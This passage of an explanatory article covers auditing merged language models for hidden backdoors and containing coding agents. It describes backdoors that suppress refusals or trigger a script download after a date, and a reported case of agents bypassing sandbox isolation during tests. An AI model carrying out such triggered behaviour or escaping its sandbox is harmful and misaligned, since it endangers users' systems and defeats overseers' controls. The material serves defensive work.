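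|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.83 | 2.50 | 94.17 | 5.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.33 | 0.83 | 87.50 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen only the two columns without it. The Llama comparison would have revealed a problem, with 19 harmful answers against 3. For Gemma, the counts were 4 against 1, which could easily be chance, and for Qwen they were the same.

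The choice of test also matters, because the malicious model improved the Llama merge's HarmBench score. It is worth using several sets of harmful requests and investigating any set on which a supposed safety model makes the merge less safe.

If a trigger scan produces a suspicious phrase, the team should add it to the requests and repeat the comparison, because even the Qwen backdoor would be obvious with the right phrase.

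The pattern of results can also suggest how many candidates are involved. If a backdoor needs two prepared models, removing either one should stop it. If two candidates carry the same backdoor independently, removing one may change little, so the team would have to leave out pairs as well. In a two-model merge, leaving out either model leaves the other on its own. A SMOKE backdoor is inactive in both cases, so the comparison can't show which model is responsible.

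Official guidance supports the general idea. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from seven other countries, describes comparing different combinations of datasets and models. Combinations that include a compromised component may give noticeably different results. The guidance adds that the extra work may not be practical for lower-risk systems. For this team, the extra work is three quick merges and three more rounds of testing.

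### Release, repair or discard

The team could try to repair the merged model, but without the trigger it couldn't tell whether the repair had worked. A safety model that makes the merge less safe isn't worth that risk, so the team discards it and informs the hosting platform. The team doesn't claim to have found a backdoor, because models without backdoors can also interfere with each other's refusals and the cause remains uncertain.

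The merge without the safety model already exists and did better on all three tests. The team runs the remaining checks on that exact file, including the trigger scan and the tests with altered dates and long conversations. It also repeats the leave-one-out comparison with the two remaining candidates. None of the results gives the team a reason to stop, so it approves the file for release.

If the safety model had behaved like Chen and colleagues' Qwen version, this audit could have approved a merged model with a working backdoor. The team therefore plans the release knowing that the audit may have missed one.

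### Limiting the harm from a missed backdoor

A coding agent can do serious damage with one short command. Zeng and colleagues point out that the command can download a script that runs with all the agent's permissions. The possible harm therefore depends on what the agent has access to, not on how much of the model the attacker changed.

According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they generate in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Zeng and colleagues also recommend logging commands, file changes and network calls.

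The team gives its agent access to one repository, where it can propose changes but can't add them to the released product. The agent runs its commands in a temporary environment that contains no passwords or customer data. From there, it can reach only the company's code server and an approved store of software packages. A person has to approve any command that changes permissions, deletes stored data or affects a live system.

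Suppose the model has a backdoor that makes it download and run a script once the date reaches 2027. The model would still produce the command, but the download would fail because the attacker's server isn't on the approved list. The blocked request would also appear in the logs, which the team keeps where the agent can't edit them.

Each of these limits can fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a serious sandbox failure from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards disabled. Human approval helps only if requests are rare enough for someone to read them properly.

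None of these limits stops a backdoor from making the agent write insecure code, because the agent is supposed to write code in the repository. The team needs a person to review the agent's changes, ideally with a separate vulnerability scanner.

The team also keeps the previous model so that it can switch back quickly. Switching back doesn't undo what the newer model has already done, so the team logs which model file made each code change. It can then find and review all of the newer model's work. After switching back, it would also replace any credentials the agent could have seen.

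### What official guidance says

OWASP's guide addresses merging most directly. It notes that merged models are popular on Hugging Face and that attackers can exploit merging to bypass reviews. In one scenario, a LoRA adapter from a compromised supplier ends up in a merge. OWASP recommends trusted sources, file hashes, signatures, a signed inventory of components and extensive red-teaming for the intended use. It also warns that an attacker can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. Its ten recommendations include auditing shared development environments but not testing a model separately after merging.

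The eight-country guidance covers third-party models in general and describes backdoors with hidden triggers. It recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, models and software that went into a system. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* also lists least-privilege deployment and continued monitoring among its recommendations for AI software. The guidance calls for organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it and to monitor its performance afterward. This leaves a gap for someone merging models, because the merged model doesn't exist yet when the candidate models are retrieved.

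The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. According to National Law Review, the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) emphasises human oversight of actions that involve AI and extends supply-chain checks to the origin and integrity of data.

A more detailed NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, will adapt the agency's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project page's title to comply with an executive order. The project will cover model weights, and its five planned use cases include single agents, groups of agents and developers. Merging isn't one of the five, but a team that merges models could use the controls for developers.

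CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents in May with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The risks it lists include agents gaining more permissions than intended and uncertainty about who is accountable for their actions.

Hosting platforms mostly check individual uploads. Chen and colleagues cite Hugging Face's work with the security company JFrog to find malicious models. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Microsoft's measures for its Foundry platform include checking where models come from, scanning containers and admitting only trusted publishers. Microsoft is also working on automatic weight analysis and cryptographic signatures.

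Zeng and colleagues want platforms to show a model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it, and to say plainly that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. It would also help if platforms listed the audit status of every model used in a merge, since the merged model can inherit a problem from any of them.

### Attacks outside research

No publicly documented attack has used a triggered backdoor in a merged model against a real target. As of November 2026, Microsoft hadn't seen anyone use Lazarus. Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that its "sleeper agent" framing went beyond the evidence.

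Attackers use some of the same routes. The eight-country guidance cites 2025 research showing that people still upload model files containing malicious code to popular platforms, where security checks miss them. Those files carry ordinary malware, not learned backdoors. The guidance also says that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it doesn't say whether any of this has produced a model with a working trigger.

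Other well-known examples came from security researchers. Mithril Security demonstrated PoisonGPT in 2023, without any merging, and the security company HiddenLayer published an attack on a model conversion service. OWASP calls both actual attacks. They show that such attacks were possible, but not how often criminals or governments use them.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A company that discovered a stolen password might never examine its model's weights. To investigate whether a backdoor was responsible, it would need the exact model file, the models that were merged to make it, and a record of what the agent did.
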